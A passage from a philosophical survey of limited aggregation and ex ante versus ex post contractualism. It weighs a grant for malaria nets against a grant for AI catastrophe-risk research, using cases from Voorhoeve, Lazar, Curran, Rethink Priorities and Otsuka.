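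Voorhoeve replies that promises work in the same way. Suppose you have a spare room and permissibly decide not to take in an asylum seeker, because it would disrupt your life. Then an old friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may not refuse him just to keep your privacy, but you may refuse him in order to house the asylum seeker. His request changes what you may do, even if you never grant it, and if you had forgotten whether he had asked, you ought to check. The analogy shows that the pattern isn't irrational in itself, but it doesn't settle whether a stranger's mortal danger works like a promise.

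Mann agrees that preventing the injuries seems right in this case, but argues that the method goes wrong in others. On her account, a headache gives the helper a reason to prevent headaches rather than injuries, but no reason to prevent headaches rather than a death, so there is no single fact about whether the headache is relevant to the choice as a whole. She accepts that rankings of pairs can't settle a cycle alone, and adds further considerations for choosing among the options.

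### Groups with mixed claims

Tomlin found a related ambiguity with only two options. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or 10 facing severe impairment. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death, and the 100 outweigh the 10. The crew therefore sets off towards the 100, then learns that one of the 100 is dying.

If a claim counts only if it is relevant to the strongest claim anywhere in the choice, the dying person's claim makes the 100 mild impairments irrelevant. That leaves one death against 10 severe impairments, which Tomlin assumes outweigh it. Adding a dying person to the group has therefore made it less worth saving, and the crew has to turn the boat around.

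Suppose instead that a claim need only be relevant to the strongest claim it directly competes with. The 100 now count, and the boat keeps its course. But if one person is dying in one group and 10 people face severe impairment in the other, a single mild impairment added to the dying person's group counts, while a billion mild impairments added to the other group do not. If the 10 had only just outweighed the death, the single mild impairment could reverse the decision. In *The relevance view*, Mann nevertheless defends limited aggregation against Tomlin and adopts the rule of direct competition.

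Van Gils, in a chapter partly written with Tomlin, tries to avoid both results by matching claims in sequence. The helper balances the strongest claim against relevant claims on the other side, sets these aside, and repeats this with the strongest remaining claim. If nine severe impairments balance the death in the lifeboat case, one severe impairment is left against 100 mild ones, and the boat keeps its course. The helper also gets the intuitive answer in the case with the billion.

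When two kinds of weaker claim could balance the same stronger one, the group that the method favors can depend on which kind is chosen. Van Gils also concedes that every version of the relevance view he knows of works only for cases with two groups.

The two grants avoid the most serious form of this problem. A net protects a small child much better than an adult, so the net users' claims differ in strength. But the strongest of these claims are also the strongest in the whole choice, and they compete directly with the claims to the AI grant. Both of the rules that Tomlin distinguishes therefore compare the AI claims with the same child's claim.

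### Lazar's principle

Lazar keeps one-to-one comparison for deciding which interests are relevant, but drops it for deciding who has a claim. He starts from duties of rescue. You might have a duty to give up both legs to save one leg for each of enough other people, even though none of them would lose as much as you, but you could never have a duty to give up your life to cure headaches.

He calls an interest a "claim" only if others would wrong you, at least to some extent, by failing to serve it. One interest "sufficiently outweighs" another if the person with the lesser interest would have to give way. His principle works as follows in cases without risk.

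1. Measure each person's interest by how much better they fare under one option than under the other.
2. Treat a competing interest as relevant to a person's interest unless the person's interest sufficiently outweighs it.
3. Add up the relevant competing interests. If together they sufficiently outweigh the person's interest, that person has no claim.
4. Choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of claims, weighted by strength.
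5. If the options tie, choose whichever produces more well-being, now counting interests without claims as well.

Voorhoeve and Lazar disagree about a patient who will lose both legs unless many other people lose one each. Voorhoeve thinks the patient has a relevant claim that the others' claims outweigh. Lazar thinks the patient has no claim at all if there are enough others. Lazar also disagrees with Kamm about choosing between saving one person and saving another while sparing a third a sore throat. On his view, the two claims to be saved tie, and step 5 lets the sore throat break the tie.

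The extra aggregation removes some of the problems that arise when there are several options. Suppose a helper must choose between saving one life, many legs or even more fingers, and the legs together outweigh the life. On Voorhoeve's view, the helper should save the legs, but should save the fingers if saving the life is no longer an option. Lazar reasons that a life sufficiently outweighs a finger and the legs outweigh a life, so the legs sufficiently outweigh a finger whether or not anyone is dying. On this view, the helper should save the legs in both cases.

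Other reversals remain, such as when the choice is between saving a small number of legs, saving a great many fingers and curing an enormous number of headaches. In Lazar's example, the option of saving fingers removes the claims of the people who may lose a leg, the option of curing headaches removes the claims of those who may lose a finger, and the headache sufferers have no claims either. Step 5 then favours curing the headaches. Without the option of saving fingers, the people who may lose a leg regain their claims and come first. Lazar defends the reversal by arguing that granting claims to the people who may lose a leg would disregard the danger to everyone who may lose a finger. But it means that curing headaches can take priority over saving legs when enough fingers are also at stake, which is close to the kind of result limited aggregation was supposed to prevent.

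## Discounting a harm by its probability before comparing

To apply the tests of relevance to the two grants, the funder needs to know how strong a person's claim is when help only lowers that person's chance of dying. The usual answer is to multiply the harm by its probability before comparing claims. Francis explains that this means treating a claim against a 1-in-10,000 chance of death like a claim against a certain harm one ten-thousandth as bad as death.

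With claims measured like this, the argument for ignoring the AI claims is short.

1. The strength of a person's claim to an act is the difference the act makes to that person's expected well-being.
2. A one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of death therefore gives a person a claim only about 1/556,000 as strong as a net user's.
3. A claim that much weaker than the strongest competing claim is irrelevant.
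4. Irrelevant claims may not be summed, however many people hold them.
5. So the 8.3 billion claims to the AI grant drop out, and the funder should buy the nets.

Anyone who accepts limited aggregation accepts that irrelevant claims may not be summed, and the ratio of 1/556,000 follows arithmetically from the estimates. Someone who grants both can dispute only how claims are measured and whether such a weak claim is irrelevant.

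### Why measure claims by prospects

Curran explains the ex ante view as a choice about whose claims to attend to. The helper lists people in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as by name or as person 1 to person 100,000,000, and then asks how much better off each can expect to be if the act goes ahead. The list excludes descriptions such as "the person who will die without treatment" because they refer to different people in different outcomes.

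Vaccination shows the appeal of discounting a harm by its probability before comparing it with other claims. A mass programme may give everyone a large benefit along with a very small risk of serious harm, and if enough people take part, somebody will almost certainly suffer that harm. Rethink Priorities, following the philosopher Johann Frick, defends such programmes on the ground that the vaccine is in each person's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed.

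The same method can also lead a helper to let someone die to spare others a little discomfort. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease, though nobody can find out which one. A pill would save that person but make all million nauseous. Curran stipulates that the nausea is worse for each of them than a one-in-a-million risk of the disease. On the ex ante view, everyone has a claim against the pill and nobody has a claim to it, even though someone will die without it. Curran thinks there is something important in both measuring each person's prospects and counting victims.

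### Arthur's two options

Curran's Catastrophic Risk case applies the argument to AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can fund either AI security research or a medical procedure. In a country of 100 million people, the research would lower each person's lifetime risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million, so expected deaths would fall from 100 to 50. The procedure would almost certainly save ten patients who have exhausted every other treatment.

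Each patient gains almost a whole life from the procedure, about two million times as much as anyone gains from the research. If Arthur may compare only one person's gain with another's, he has to treat the patients. Curran argues that limited aggregation requires the same unless a tiny risk of death is relevant to a near-certain death, and she finds it implausible that it is.

She gives three reasons. The first is the separateness of persons. Nobody will experience the sum of 100 million slightly worse prospects, so a claim based on that sum would belong to no one. The second is respect, because weighing minute risks against the deaths of ten people seems not to take seriously what the ten stand to lose. The third is the sacrifice test, which she thinks small risks fail.

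The appeal to separateness would again rule out too much. Nobody experiences the sum of ten deaths either, yet limited aggregation lets Arthur add up the patients' claims. The appeal to respect, as noted earlier, depends on a prior view of which claims are big enough to count. Curran's verdict therefore has to rest mostly on the sacrifice test.

Curran's main target is longtermism, the view that helping people in the very far future is often the best or the right thing to do. But the people at risk in Catastrophic Risk are alive now, so the argument applies to a funder who cares only about living people. On her account, each claim is weak because one donation can remove so little of the danger, even if the danger itself is large. She allows that people who face a large risk might deserve some priority because their prospects are worse, and leaves open how much. That priority would have to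 multiply the strength of an AI claim by about 28,000 to raise it to even a twentieth of a net user's claim.

Curran's other paper applies the ex ante view to a case with less extreme numbers. In Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove that risk. The same money would pay for an expensive treatment that is almost certain to save one man who already has the disease. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation. On a contractualist view that allows no aggregation and measures claims ex ante, the helper must treat the one man, because his claim is 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's. Curran admits that the pill looks much like ordinary public health policy, and that many readers will take the verdict as a reason to reject contractualism.

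### From trivial harms to trivial chances

The Rethink Priorities paper, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, reaches its conclusion in three steps. The first concerns harms that are certain to happen unless a helper steps in. Contractualism recommends preventing a few grave harms of this kind rather than a far larger number of tiny ones. The paper supports this with Scanlon's Transmitter Room, where freeing Jones causes the viewers' loss. Causing a loss is harder to justify than failing to prevent one, so if the rescuers should free Jones, a helper should certainly prevent a grave harm rather than many trivial ones. This step leaves room for limited aggregation, since a contractualist can hold that sparing a million people shocks slightly milder than Jones's takes priority over sparing one person shocks like his.

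The next step extends the principle from small harms to small chances of large harms. It assumes ex ante contractualism, on which the strength of a person's claim depends at least partly on the change in their expected value. (Scanlon takes the ex post view.) In a case called Different Probabilities, Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. A helper can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all 200. Helping the 200 saves two lives in expectation, and helping Amy saves half a life. Fischer and his collaborator think that Amy's claim probably wins, because each of the other claims is as weak compared with hers as a football fan's ten minutes of frustration is compared with Jones's shocks.

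That comparison is weak, because a 1 per cent chance of dying is far more serious than missing part of a match. It is about 100,000 times the risk of a car journey, based on the figure Francis cites of roughly one fatal injury per ten million trips in the United States. The verdict on Amy is easy to defend if aggregation is never allowed, but under limited aggregation it needs a relevance threshold above 1/50. The sacrifice test doesn't clearly support a threshold that high. It is far from obvious that a person must accept a 1 per cent chance of death to remove a stranger's 50 per cent chance, and if a person is permitted to refuse, the 200 claims pass the test and may well outweigh Amy's.

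Fischer and his collaborator allow that some differences in probability may matter less than this. For example, they accept that a helper might have to remove a 49 per cent risk from 1,000 people rather than a 50 per cent risk from one.

The final step applies the principle to charities. A donation to a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation lowers some people's risk of death, and work against extinction lowers the risk for many more people by comparatively tiny amounts. The paper gives few figures for these amounts, but it mentions a common assumption that efforts to reduce the risk of extinction might lower it by one part in 10,000, and multiplies this by the size of the risk. For the largest human-made danger other than AI, which Toby Ord puts at 1 in 30, the reduction would be 1 in 300,000. That is 1/167 of the reduction a bed net gives its user in the running example. It would be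 irrelevant with a threshold of 1/20 and relevant with a threshold of 1/200, so for an effort on that scale the paper's conclusion depends on where the threshold lies. A $10,000 grant would reduce the risk by far less. Rethink Priorities also concedes that AI work would be the better choice if the danger, and the difference a donor can make to it, were large enough.

### Cash transfers and a vaccine that kills known children

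Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, reaches a similar verdict without first extending a principle about trivial harms. In the paper's example, Sarah has $1 million to donate. She can help about a thousand extremely poor families by giving it to GiveDirectly, which would pass it on to them as cash. Or she can give it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI, for a very small probability of greatly improving the lives of an extremely large number of future people. Heikkinen thinks that, on the most plausible views that restrict aggregation, Sarah should choose the cash transfers.

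The argument rests on a choice between two vaccines, simplified from Frick's work. A million children will die unless they all get the same vaccine. Vaccine A is 99 per cent effective, so 10,000 children will die, but nobody can tell which. Vaccine B works perfectly against the disease but kills carriers of a particular gene, and the doctors know exactly which 10,000 children carry it. Heikkinen takes it as clear that the doctors should choose A, under which each child has a 1 per cent risk of dying, and argues that only the ex ante view can explain why. On that view, claims depend on prospects, so a certain benefit creates a stronger claim than an uncertain benefit of the same size, and Sarah should satisfy the stronger claims.

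The vaccine case is persuasive, but it supports less than Sarah's choice requires. Both vaccines have the same expected number of deaths, so a person will also choose A if they think concentrated risks are somewhat worse than widely shared ones, or if they use the distribution of risk only to break ties. Neither view implies that a 1 per cent risk counts for nothing. The two grants have different expected totals, and choosing the nets means saving about six fewer lives in expectation.

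Heikkinen follows Frick in treating the strongest individual claim as only one of the things that make an act right. If certain benefits always came first, a helper would have to let any number of unidentified people die to save one known person. For the same reason, Heikkinen assumes that the AI donation does more expected good than the cash, but not overwhelmingly more. The AI grant's lead over the nets, about four to one, is probably small enough to meet that condition. At a thousand to one, Heikkinen's argument would no longer clearly favour the nets.

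Heikkinen also doesn't conclude that donors should give up on AI work. Heikkinen instead advises longtermists to argue against restrictions on aggregation, since nearly everything they want to fund depends on adding up small chances or small benefits.

In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) compares malaria nets with AI alignment research under a stricter assumption, that the number of people affected never matters. She too finds that the probability of making a difference to someone counts heavily, and that this favours near- and medium-term problems over far-future ones.

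### How permissive the threshold would have to be

The choices described so far differ enormously in how unequal the claims are.

| Choice | Weaker claim as a fraction of the stronger | Expected lives saved: many weak claims against few strong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Different Probabilities | 1/50 | 2 against 0.5 |
| Chancy Treatment | 1/20,000 | 5,000 against 1 |
| The two grants | 1/556,000 | 8.3 against 2 |
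| Catastrophic Risk | 1/2,000,000 | 50 against 10 |

Sixty years contain about 526,000 hours, so an AI claim is roughly as small relative to a net user's claim as one hour of life is to sixty years. If a funder takes the ex ante view and applies the same threshold ratio to claims of every size, counting the AI claims requires a threshold low enough that one hour of one person's life also counts against sixty years of another's.

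On the invented figures used earlier, a headache is 1/91,000 as bad as a death, so such a threshold would also let headaches count against a death. Limited aggregation would then lose the judgement it was meant to protect. In Chancy Treatment, by contrast, a threshold of 1/50,000 would exclude headaches and still support giving everyone the pill.

The headache figure is rough. If a headache were no worse than losing half an hour of healthy life, a threshold could in principle fall between the headache and the AI claim. But a view that excluded only headaches that mild would hardly satisfy people who think no number of day-long headaches can outweigh a death.

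The estimate of the AI grant's effect is much less certain. The earlier figures for $10,000 ran from 0.07 to 109 in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the AI claim is between about 1/8,000,000 and 1/5,100 as strong as the average net user's claim. Near the upper end, it is stronger relative to its rival than a headache is relative to death, but still far too weak to count under a threshold that includes a lost leg and excludes a lost finger. With a threshold of 1/20, a cut in risk has to be at least 1 in 36,000 to count against the average net user's claim, which is about 250 times the most optimistic figure for the grant. Against the claim of a young child in Ituri, which is 15 times as strong, the cut would have to be at least 1 in 2,400.

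So if a chance of death can be treated as a guaranteed harm of the same expected size, disagreement about how much good AI safety work does will rarely change the conclusion. A funder could double or halve the estimate many times and the claims would still be irrelevant. The weak point is the assumption that the sacrifice test applies to a small chance of a terrible harm in the same way as it applies to a small harm.

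### Crossing the road for a choking child

Curran tests this assumption with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Nobody else is around, and the child will probably suffocate unless he helps. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor. Harry can't see any traffic, but there is a very small risk that a vehicle will appear and kill him as he crosses. Curran expects most people to agree that it would be wrong for him not to cross. She infers that a tiny risk of death fails the sacrifice test against a large risk of death, much as a headache does against a death.

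She doesn't say how risky the crossing is. If the child is sure to die without him, a risk of about 1 in 556,000 would make Harry's claim to stay safe as strong, relative to the child's claim, as an AI claim is relative to its rival. At one fatal injury per ten million trips, that is the risk of about 18 car journeys. It is hard to imagine anyone excusing Harry for not crossing because of it. He could surely refuse if the risk were 1 in 10, so his duty ends at some risk between these two.

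In one respect the case demands more of Harry than the argument needs, because he has to take on a new danger. People who give way to the net users would only go without some protection from a danger they already face, and Lazar warned that the sacrifice test is about giving up a benefit in this way. But if Harry must accept an extra risk for the child's sake, he would presumably also have to forgo an equally small reduction in risk.

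It is less clear what the duty shows about relevance. Harry's risk may be irrelevant to the child's danger, or it may be a relevant claim that the child's much stronger claim outweighs. Under Curran's wording of the sacrifice test, Harry's duty to cross settles the question. But a full aggregationist also thinks Harry must cross, simply because the child's likely death is so much worse than his small risk.

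Harry must cross even though, like the man facing paraplegia in Voorhoeve's illustration, he may give his own interests extra weight. The child's claim must therefore outweigh his by a wide margin. Enough claims like Harry's could still together outweigh the child's, unless such claims are irrelevant to it. The case has only Harry on one side and the child on the other, so it doesn't show whether his claim is irrelevant or just much weaker.

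An experiment suggests that many people do keep them apart. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff asked 138 Americans whether a hospital manager should use extra resources to save one patient's life each quarter or to save many severed fingers. About two thirds thought the manager should save the life, no matter how many fingers could be saved instead. The participants then read about someone trapped in a burning building and picked the most serious injury they would be morally required to accept to save that person's life.

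If Voorhoeve is right, those who refused to count fingers should think that a person must give up a finger to save a life, and those who counted fingers should think that a person may refuse. The results partly fit this prediction. Among those who refused to count fingers, 41 per cent thought their duty stopped short of losing a finger, compared with 60 per cent of those who counted them, a statistically significant difference. But across the full range of injuries, the correlation between the two judgements was only 0.16 and narrowly missed significance. Kneer and Viehoff conclude that the data don't clearly support the link.

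The answers most relevant to Curran's argument came from people who thought that enough lost fingers could outweigh a life. About 40 per cent of them also thought that a person must accept the loss of a finger, or something worse, to save someone. The sacrifice test rules out holding both views. The group had fewer than 50 people, the injuries were certain rather than merely possible, and, as Kneer and Viehoff point out, surveys can't refute a claim about what morality requires. Still, some people evidently think that a harm can count even if a person must accept it to save someone.

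Curran reports a suggestion that some people would judge the case differently if saving the choking person meant entering a lottery with a low chance of death instead of facing the risk from the road. She isn't sure she shares this reaction, and would in any case give more weight to how people handle everyday risks, especially if a moral theory is supposed to have practical uses.

A simple explanation for the difference is that Harry would probably cross the same road to buy a newspaper, so he can hardly cite the danger as a reason not to help a choking child. A death lottery has no everyday equivalent, and people tend to picture the losing ticket. If the probabilities are equal, the ex ante view has to treat the road and the lottery alike, and Curran may be right that the road is the better guide. But the funder's choice looks more like the lottery, because it involves stated probabilities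 and billions of strangers.

Unlike Harry's road, a lottery can vary the number of people who bear the risk. Suppose that the only way to save the child is for a million people each to enter an independent lottery with a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. That is the risk of about 100 car journeys, and each person, asked alone to take it to save the child, would arguably have to agree. Across all million people, the expected number of deaths is ten. A helper who decides on behalf of all of them, and who regards each person's risk as irrelevant, has to hold the lottery even though it saves only one child. Hardly anyone would accept that, and Francis bases an objection to the ex ante view on cases with this structure. By contrast, if a million people each accept a headache to save the child, nobody suffers anything worse than a headache.

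An AI catastrophe, however, is more like a single draw for everyone than a million independent draws. In that single draw, there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that all million people die, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is still ten, but almost certainly nobody dies and the child lives. Holding this lottery seems less clearly wrong, though some people will find it just as bad. The ex ante view doesn't distinguish between the two lotteries, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both.

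## The small chances that malaria nets give

So far the ex ante view has favoured the nets because a net user gains much more than anyone gains from the AI grant. But a net cuts its user's risk of death by only about 1 in 1,800, so the user's claim is also very small compared with that of someone who is sure to die without help.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that if a donor gave 1,000 nets to 1,000 people who would certainly die of malaria without them, those people's claims would obviously be strong. But it says an ordinary donation is more like giving nets to people picked at random in some region. The paper concludes only that each net user's risk falls, which is enough for its comparison with extinction work.

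The same reasoning counts against the nets when the alternative is to save a dying patient. In the paper's example, Amy's claim is only 50 times as strong as each of the 200 claims that it probably overrides. The claim of someone facing certain death is 1,800 times as strong as the average net user's. With a relevance threshold of 1/20, the average net user's claim is irrelevant whenever the money could instead cut one person's risk of death by more than 1 in 90, as plenty of hospital treatments presumably do.

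### A billion dollars for Mary

A commenter on the Rethink Priorities paper turned this into an objection. Mary has a rare disease that will almost certainly kill her, and curing her would cost about $1 billion. That comes to $3 for each of the roughly 330 million people in the United States. Losing $3 is trivial next to losing a life, so if claims can only be compared one by one, everyone has to pay.

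Some people may accept that. But $3 is roughly what it costs to protect one person in the running example, where $10,000 buys nets for 3,600 users. The billion dollars would protect about 360 million people and save about 200,000 lives. If a 1-in-1,800 chance of being saved by a net is irrelevant when weighed against Mary's certain death, the funder has to cure Mary and let those 200,000 people die.

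The commenter thinks this makes a moral principle out of the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to care more about a known victim than about statistical ones. The price is extravagant, but the commenter guesses that someone who followed the view in practice would pay closer to $1 million to save a life, enough to save about 200 people with nets.

Another commenter suggests that, on the ex ante view, donors should perhaps help people they know or people in small communities, who would gain less but much more certainly. On the invented figures used earlier, losing a leg is a tenth as bad as death. A person who is certain to lose a leg has a claim 180 times as strong as the average net user's, so with a threshold of 1/20, saving that leg takes priority over giving nets to any number of average users.

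### Fischer's replies

Fischer replied that he was defending only the conditional claim in the title, that if contractualism is true, donors should fund the nets. He therefore worried more that contractualism might not favour nets than that it might be false, and Mary's case raises both worries.

He suggests considering only the options that a philanthropist takes seriously. If all of these do a lot of good in expectation, Mary's cure won't be among them, and the nets can still beat the AI grant. But the philanthropist has then excluded Mary by adding up the lives that the money could save elsewhere, which is the kind of sum the view rules out. Rethink Priorities also opens the paper by asking donors to imagine justifying themselves to a desperately poor person whose child may die because the money went elsewhere. Mary could demand a justification too, and she would hardly be satisfied to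 hear that her cure wasn't one of the options considered.

Fischer also proposes that people have weaker claims to large amounts of money than to small ones, and says that somebody would have to do the calculation. He gives no formula, but there are two obvious ways to do it.

One way to compare these claims is to divide each person's expected benefit by the cost of helping that person alone. A net user gets 1/5,000 of a life per dollar, and Mary gets a billionth. Nobody can buy protection from an AI catastrophe for just one person, so each beneficiary of the AI grant gets a billionth of a life for the full $10,000, or one ten-trillionth per dollar. This method ranks nets first, as Fischer wants, but it penalises anything that protects many people at once. Suppose a $1 million sea wall would save a town of 10,000 people from certain death. Each resident's claim is a millionth of a life per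 dollar, 200 times weaker than a net user's, so the funder would have to buy nets and save 200 people instead of 10,000.

The other way is to split shared costs among the beneficiaries. The sea wall then wins easily, but so does the AI grant. Each person's share of the $10,000 is about a millionth of a dollar, so the benefit is about 1/1,200 of a life per dollar, four times what a net user gets. This method only ranks the options by expected lives saved per dollar, as full aggregation does.

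Fischer replies more generally that the problem of statistical lives is bad for the ex ante view but not fatal. He thinks every moral theory has horrible implications, so he prefers to look for actions that several theories all support. Nets do fairly well by this standard. Full aggregation puts the AI grant first, the nets second and Mary last, while the ex ante view with a threshold of 1/20 reverses the order. A funder who gives some credence to both views could reasonably settle on the nets as a compromise, but that doesn't show that contractualism itself favours them.

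A third commenter appealed to relevance, and Fischer said he would have done the same. On this proposal, any chance of death, however small, is relevant to any other death, while an ice cream or a headache never is. Net users' claims then count against Mary's and outweigh it by about 200,000 to 1. But the rule also makes a one-in-a-billion chance of death relevant, so the AI claims count against the net users' claims and outweigh them by 8.3 to 2. The 200 people would also outweigh Amy, by two expected deaths to half of one. The commenter offered the rule only as one that a defender of limited aggregation could adopt, but Fischer can't adopt it and keep his conclusion about extinction work.

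### Thresholds that favour the nets over both

The threshold must be no higher than 1/1,800 for the average net user's claim to count against certain death. It must be above 1/556,000 to exclude the AI claims when they compete with that net user's claim. Excluding headaches when a life is at stake raises that lower limit to about 1/91,000.

The range narrows as the AI grant becomes more effective. If a net cuts its user's risk by *n* and the AI grant cuts everyone's risk by *r*, the threshold must lie between *r*/*n* and *n*, which is possible only if *r* is smaller than *n*². For *n* = 1/1,800, this means the AI grant must cut each person's risk by less than 1 in 3.24 million, or about 309 in a billion. With the most optimistic earlier figure, 109 in a billion, the threshold must lie between 1/5,100 and 1/1,800.

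Thresholds this low fit badly with the judgements that make limited aggregation attractive. For someone with 50 years left to live, 1/1,800 of a death is about ten days of healthy life. If the threshold is that low, sparing enough people ten days of illness takes priority over saving a life. The sacrifice test seems to rule this out, because hardly anyone thinks a person may let a stranger die to avoid ten days in bed. Voorhoeve and Lazar assume that a lost finger is irrelevant to a death, which puts the threshold above 1/100 and so also excludes the average net user.

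A defender of the nets could instead apply the sacrifice test directly to the chances. At the rate Francis cites, a 1-in-1,800 risk of death equals the risk of about 5,600 car journeys, and it isn't obvious that a person must accept that risk to save a stranger. But a person surely must give up a one-in-a-billion gain in safety, a hundredth of the risk of one journey, to cut a stranger's risk by 1 in 1,800. The test would therefore count the nets against Mary and exclude the AI grant, without being designed to do so.

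Most people, however, would presumably rather run a 1-in-1,800 risk of death than lose a finger. If they must give up a finger to save a stranger, they can hardly refuse to run a risk that they consider a lighter burden. So only people who think they may keep the finger can use this defence. They also have to treat a 1-in-1,800 chance of death as worse than a certain loss of ten days, although the expected loss is the same. To do so, they must give up the simple discounting that the ex ante argument relied on.

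Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives contractualists a reason to favour some victims over others without setting a numerical threshold. Suppose you must either point a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at someone and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The probability of killing someone is the same. Zameska, whose version of contractualism doesn't discount harms by their probability, argues that you should destroy the box, because you owe a justification only to actual people and the box may be empty. This argument doesn't distinguish between the two grants, because everyone the AI grant would protect is already alive, like the person facing the revolver, and only what will happen to them is uncertain.

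### Knowing who is most at risk

Some net users gain much more than the average. A young child in Ituri, for example, gains a 1 in 120 chance of being saved. But a relevance threshold that excludes a lost finger would also exclude this child's claim when weighed against the claim of someone facing certain death.

People with weakened immune systems may gain even more. In the Rethink Priorities discussion, a commenter considers places with 300 malaria cases a year per 1,000 people. If malaria killed half of the people with weak immunity who caught it, their yearly risk of dying from it would be about 15 per cent. The commenter calls this estimate naive, because one person may account for several cases and families may already have bought nets for their most vulnerable members. If a net removes half the risk, it lowers such a person's risk by 7.5 percentage points, or about 1 in 13. With a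 threshold of 1/20, that reduction is large enough to be weighed against a certain death, and 14 such people together outweigh Mary.

There would almost certainly be 14 such people among 360 million net users. But on the ex ante view, the strength of their claims depends on what the funder knows about each of them. If the funder knows that some users are unusually vulnerable but not which ones, everyone's claim stays at the average, and Mary gets the billion dollars. If a clinic then supplies 14 names, the funder must buy the nets. Learning the names doesn't change the nets or anyone's health, and almost all of the 200,000 people whom the nets would save still have claims that don't count.

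Rüger (2018) argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that knowing a victim's identity shouldn't make this kind of difference. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at Zeta's box or at the other 25. The bullet would kill Zeta. The other boxes have thicker glass that would deflect the bullets, but flying debris would disfigure the hostages and leave them at 9.5 on a 0-to-10 scale of well-being. A contractualist should choose the 25 boxes and save Zeta.

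Suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is behind the thin glass. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.6 if the villain fires at the thin box and 9.5 if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, you should let him kill whoever is in the thin box. Limited aggregation doesn't change this, because that option gives all 26 hostages better prospects. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should affect whether someone dies.

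Johann Frick, whose version of the ex ante view Rüger criticises, does allow a helper to skip identifying the victims if the test would cost too much. That exception doesn't apply here, because finding 14 vulnerable people should cost little compared with a billion dollars.

### Mary, nets and AI work together

A billion dollars might buy a much larger cut in everyone's risk from AI, so to keep the running example's figures, suppose Mary's cure costs only $10,000. The funder can then save Mary, buy the nets or fund the AI work. Suppose also that the funder knows of no especially vulnerable net users, and treats each chance of death as a harm that is certain to occur and has the same expected size.

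| Relevance threshold | Comparing the options in pairs | Voorhoeve's rule | Lazar's principle | If Mary can no longer be saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | Mary beats both; nets beat AI | Mary | Mary | Nets on both |
| 1/10,000 | Nets beat both; Mary beats AI | Nets | Nets | Nets on both |
| 1/1,000,000 | Nets beat Mary; AI beats nets; Mary beats AI | Nets | Nets | AI for Voorhoeve, nets for Lazar |

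Mann's pairwise account gives the same answers in the first two rows. In the last row, the pairs form a cycle like the one in her case of death, injuries and headaches. The nets correspond to the injuries, so she would presumably choose the nets. Van Gils's matching method gives no answer in any row because it works only for two groups.

With a threshold of 1/1,000,000, Voorhoeve's rule again makes the choice depend on Mary, whom the funder won't save either way. The funder buys the nets if she is alive, but funds the AI work if she has already died. On Lazar's principle, the funder buys the nets in both cases. Even without Mary, the net users' interests add up to two expected lives, about two billion times what any one person gains from the AI grant, so nobody has a claim to the grant.

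## Counting the deaths that may happen rather than each person's risk

On the ex ante view, the average net user's claim counts as only 1/1,800 of a claim against death, so it looks weak next to Mary's. On the ex post view, we instead consider the two deaths that the nets would prevent on average, and each of those victims would lose as much as Mary.

### Claims of people nobody can name

Otsuka (2015) supports this approach in *Risking life and limb* with a series of cases that Steuwer (2021) retells and extends in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and the government can deal with it in two ways, each with a side effect. One will make a man in Florida called Bob Johnson lose a leg. The other will kill exactly one of California's 40 million residents. In the version called Dust, the victim will be the one Californian with a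 certain genetic predisposition. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick the victim at random.

On the usual ex ante view, each Californian faces only a one-in-40-million risk of death, which is trivial compared with losing a leg. Otsuka thinks the government should still choose Florida in both cases, because somebody in California will otherwise die. That person is as real as Bob Johnson, so the government should give full weight to their claim to be saved from death.

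Steuwer agrees about Dust but not about Wheel. He thinks a person who is already doomed has a full claim even if nobody can identify them, but no Californian is doomed before the wheel spins. This view would remove one oddity from the comparison with Mary. Net users with weakened immune systems are particular people even if no clinic has named them, so Steuwer can count their stronger claims from the start. His view gives ordinary users less support if future chance events will decide which of them die of malaria.

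In Wheel, one death is certain. In another case, Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and has a one-in-40-million chance of firing. The chance that at least one person dies is 63 per cent, at least two 26 per cent and at least three 8 per cent. Steuwer suggests that ex post theorists rank the people in each possible outcome by how badly the decision harms them. They can then discount the claim of "the worst-off Californian" by the 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, and discount claims further down the list more heavily.

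The same method works for the nets. If the users' deaths are independent of one another, the claims have these strengths, as percentages of a claim against certain death:

| Claim | Strength |
|---|---|
| First person saved | 86% |
| Second person saved | 59% |
| Third person saved | 32% |
| Fourth person saved | 14% |
| Fifth person saved | 5% |

With a relevance threshold of 1/20, all five claims count against Mary's certain death. They total 1.98 lives to her one, so the funder should buy the nets if her cure costs $10,000. If it costs a billion dollars, the same money would buy enough nets that nearly 200,000 people would have claims almost as strong as hers. So on the ex post view, unlike the ex ante view, a funder can refuse to count lost fingers against a death and still choose the nets over Mary's cure.

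The assumption of independence is only roughly right, because a bad malaria season or a faulty batch of nets affects many users at once. But the result doesn't depend on exact figures. Even if the nets saved one life on average instead of two, the first claim would still have 63 per cent of its full strength.

### Mass vaccination

Giving full weight to whoever turns out to be the victim can also rule out policies that are good for everyone. In a case that Francis takes from Johann Frick, a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but expose each to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination seems to be in every child's interest. But it will kill about 100 of them, and on the ex post view those children have claims against death.

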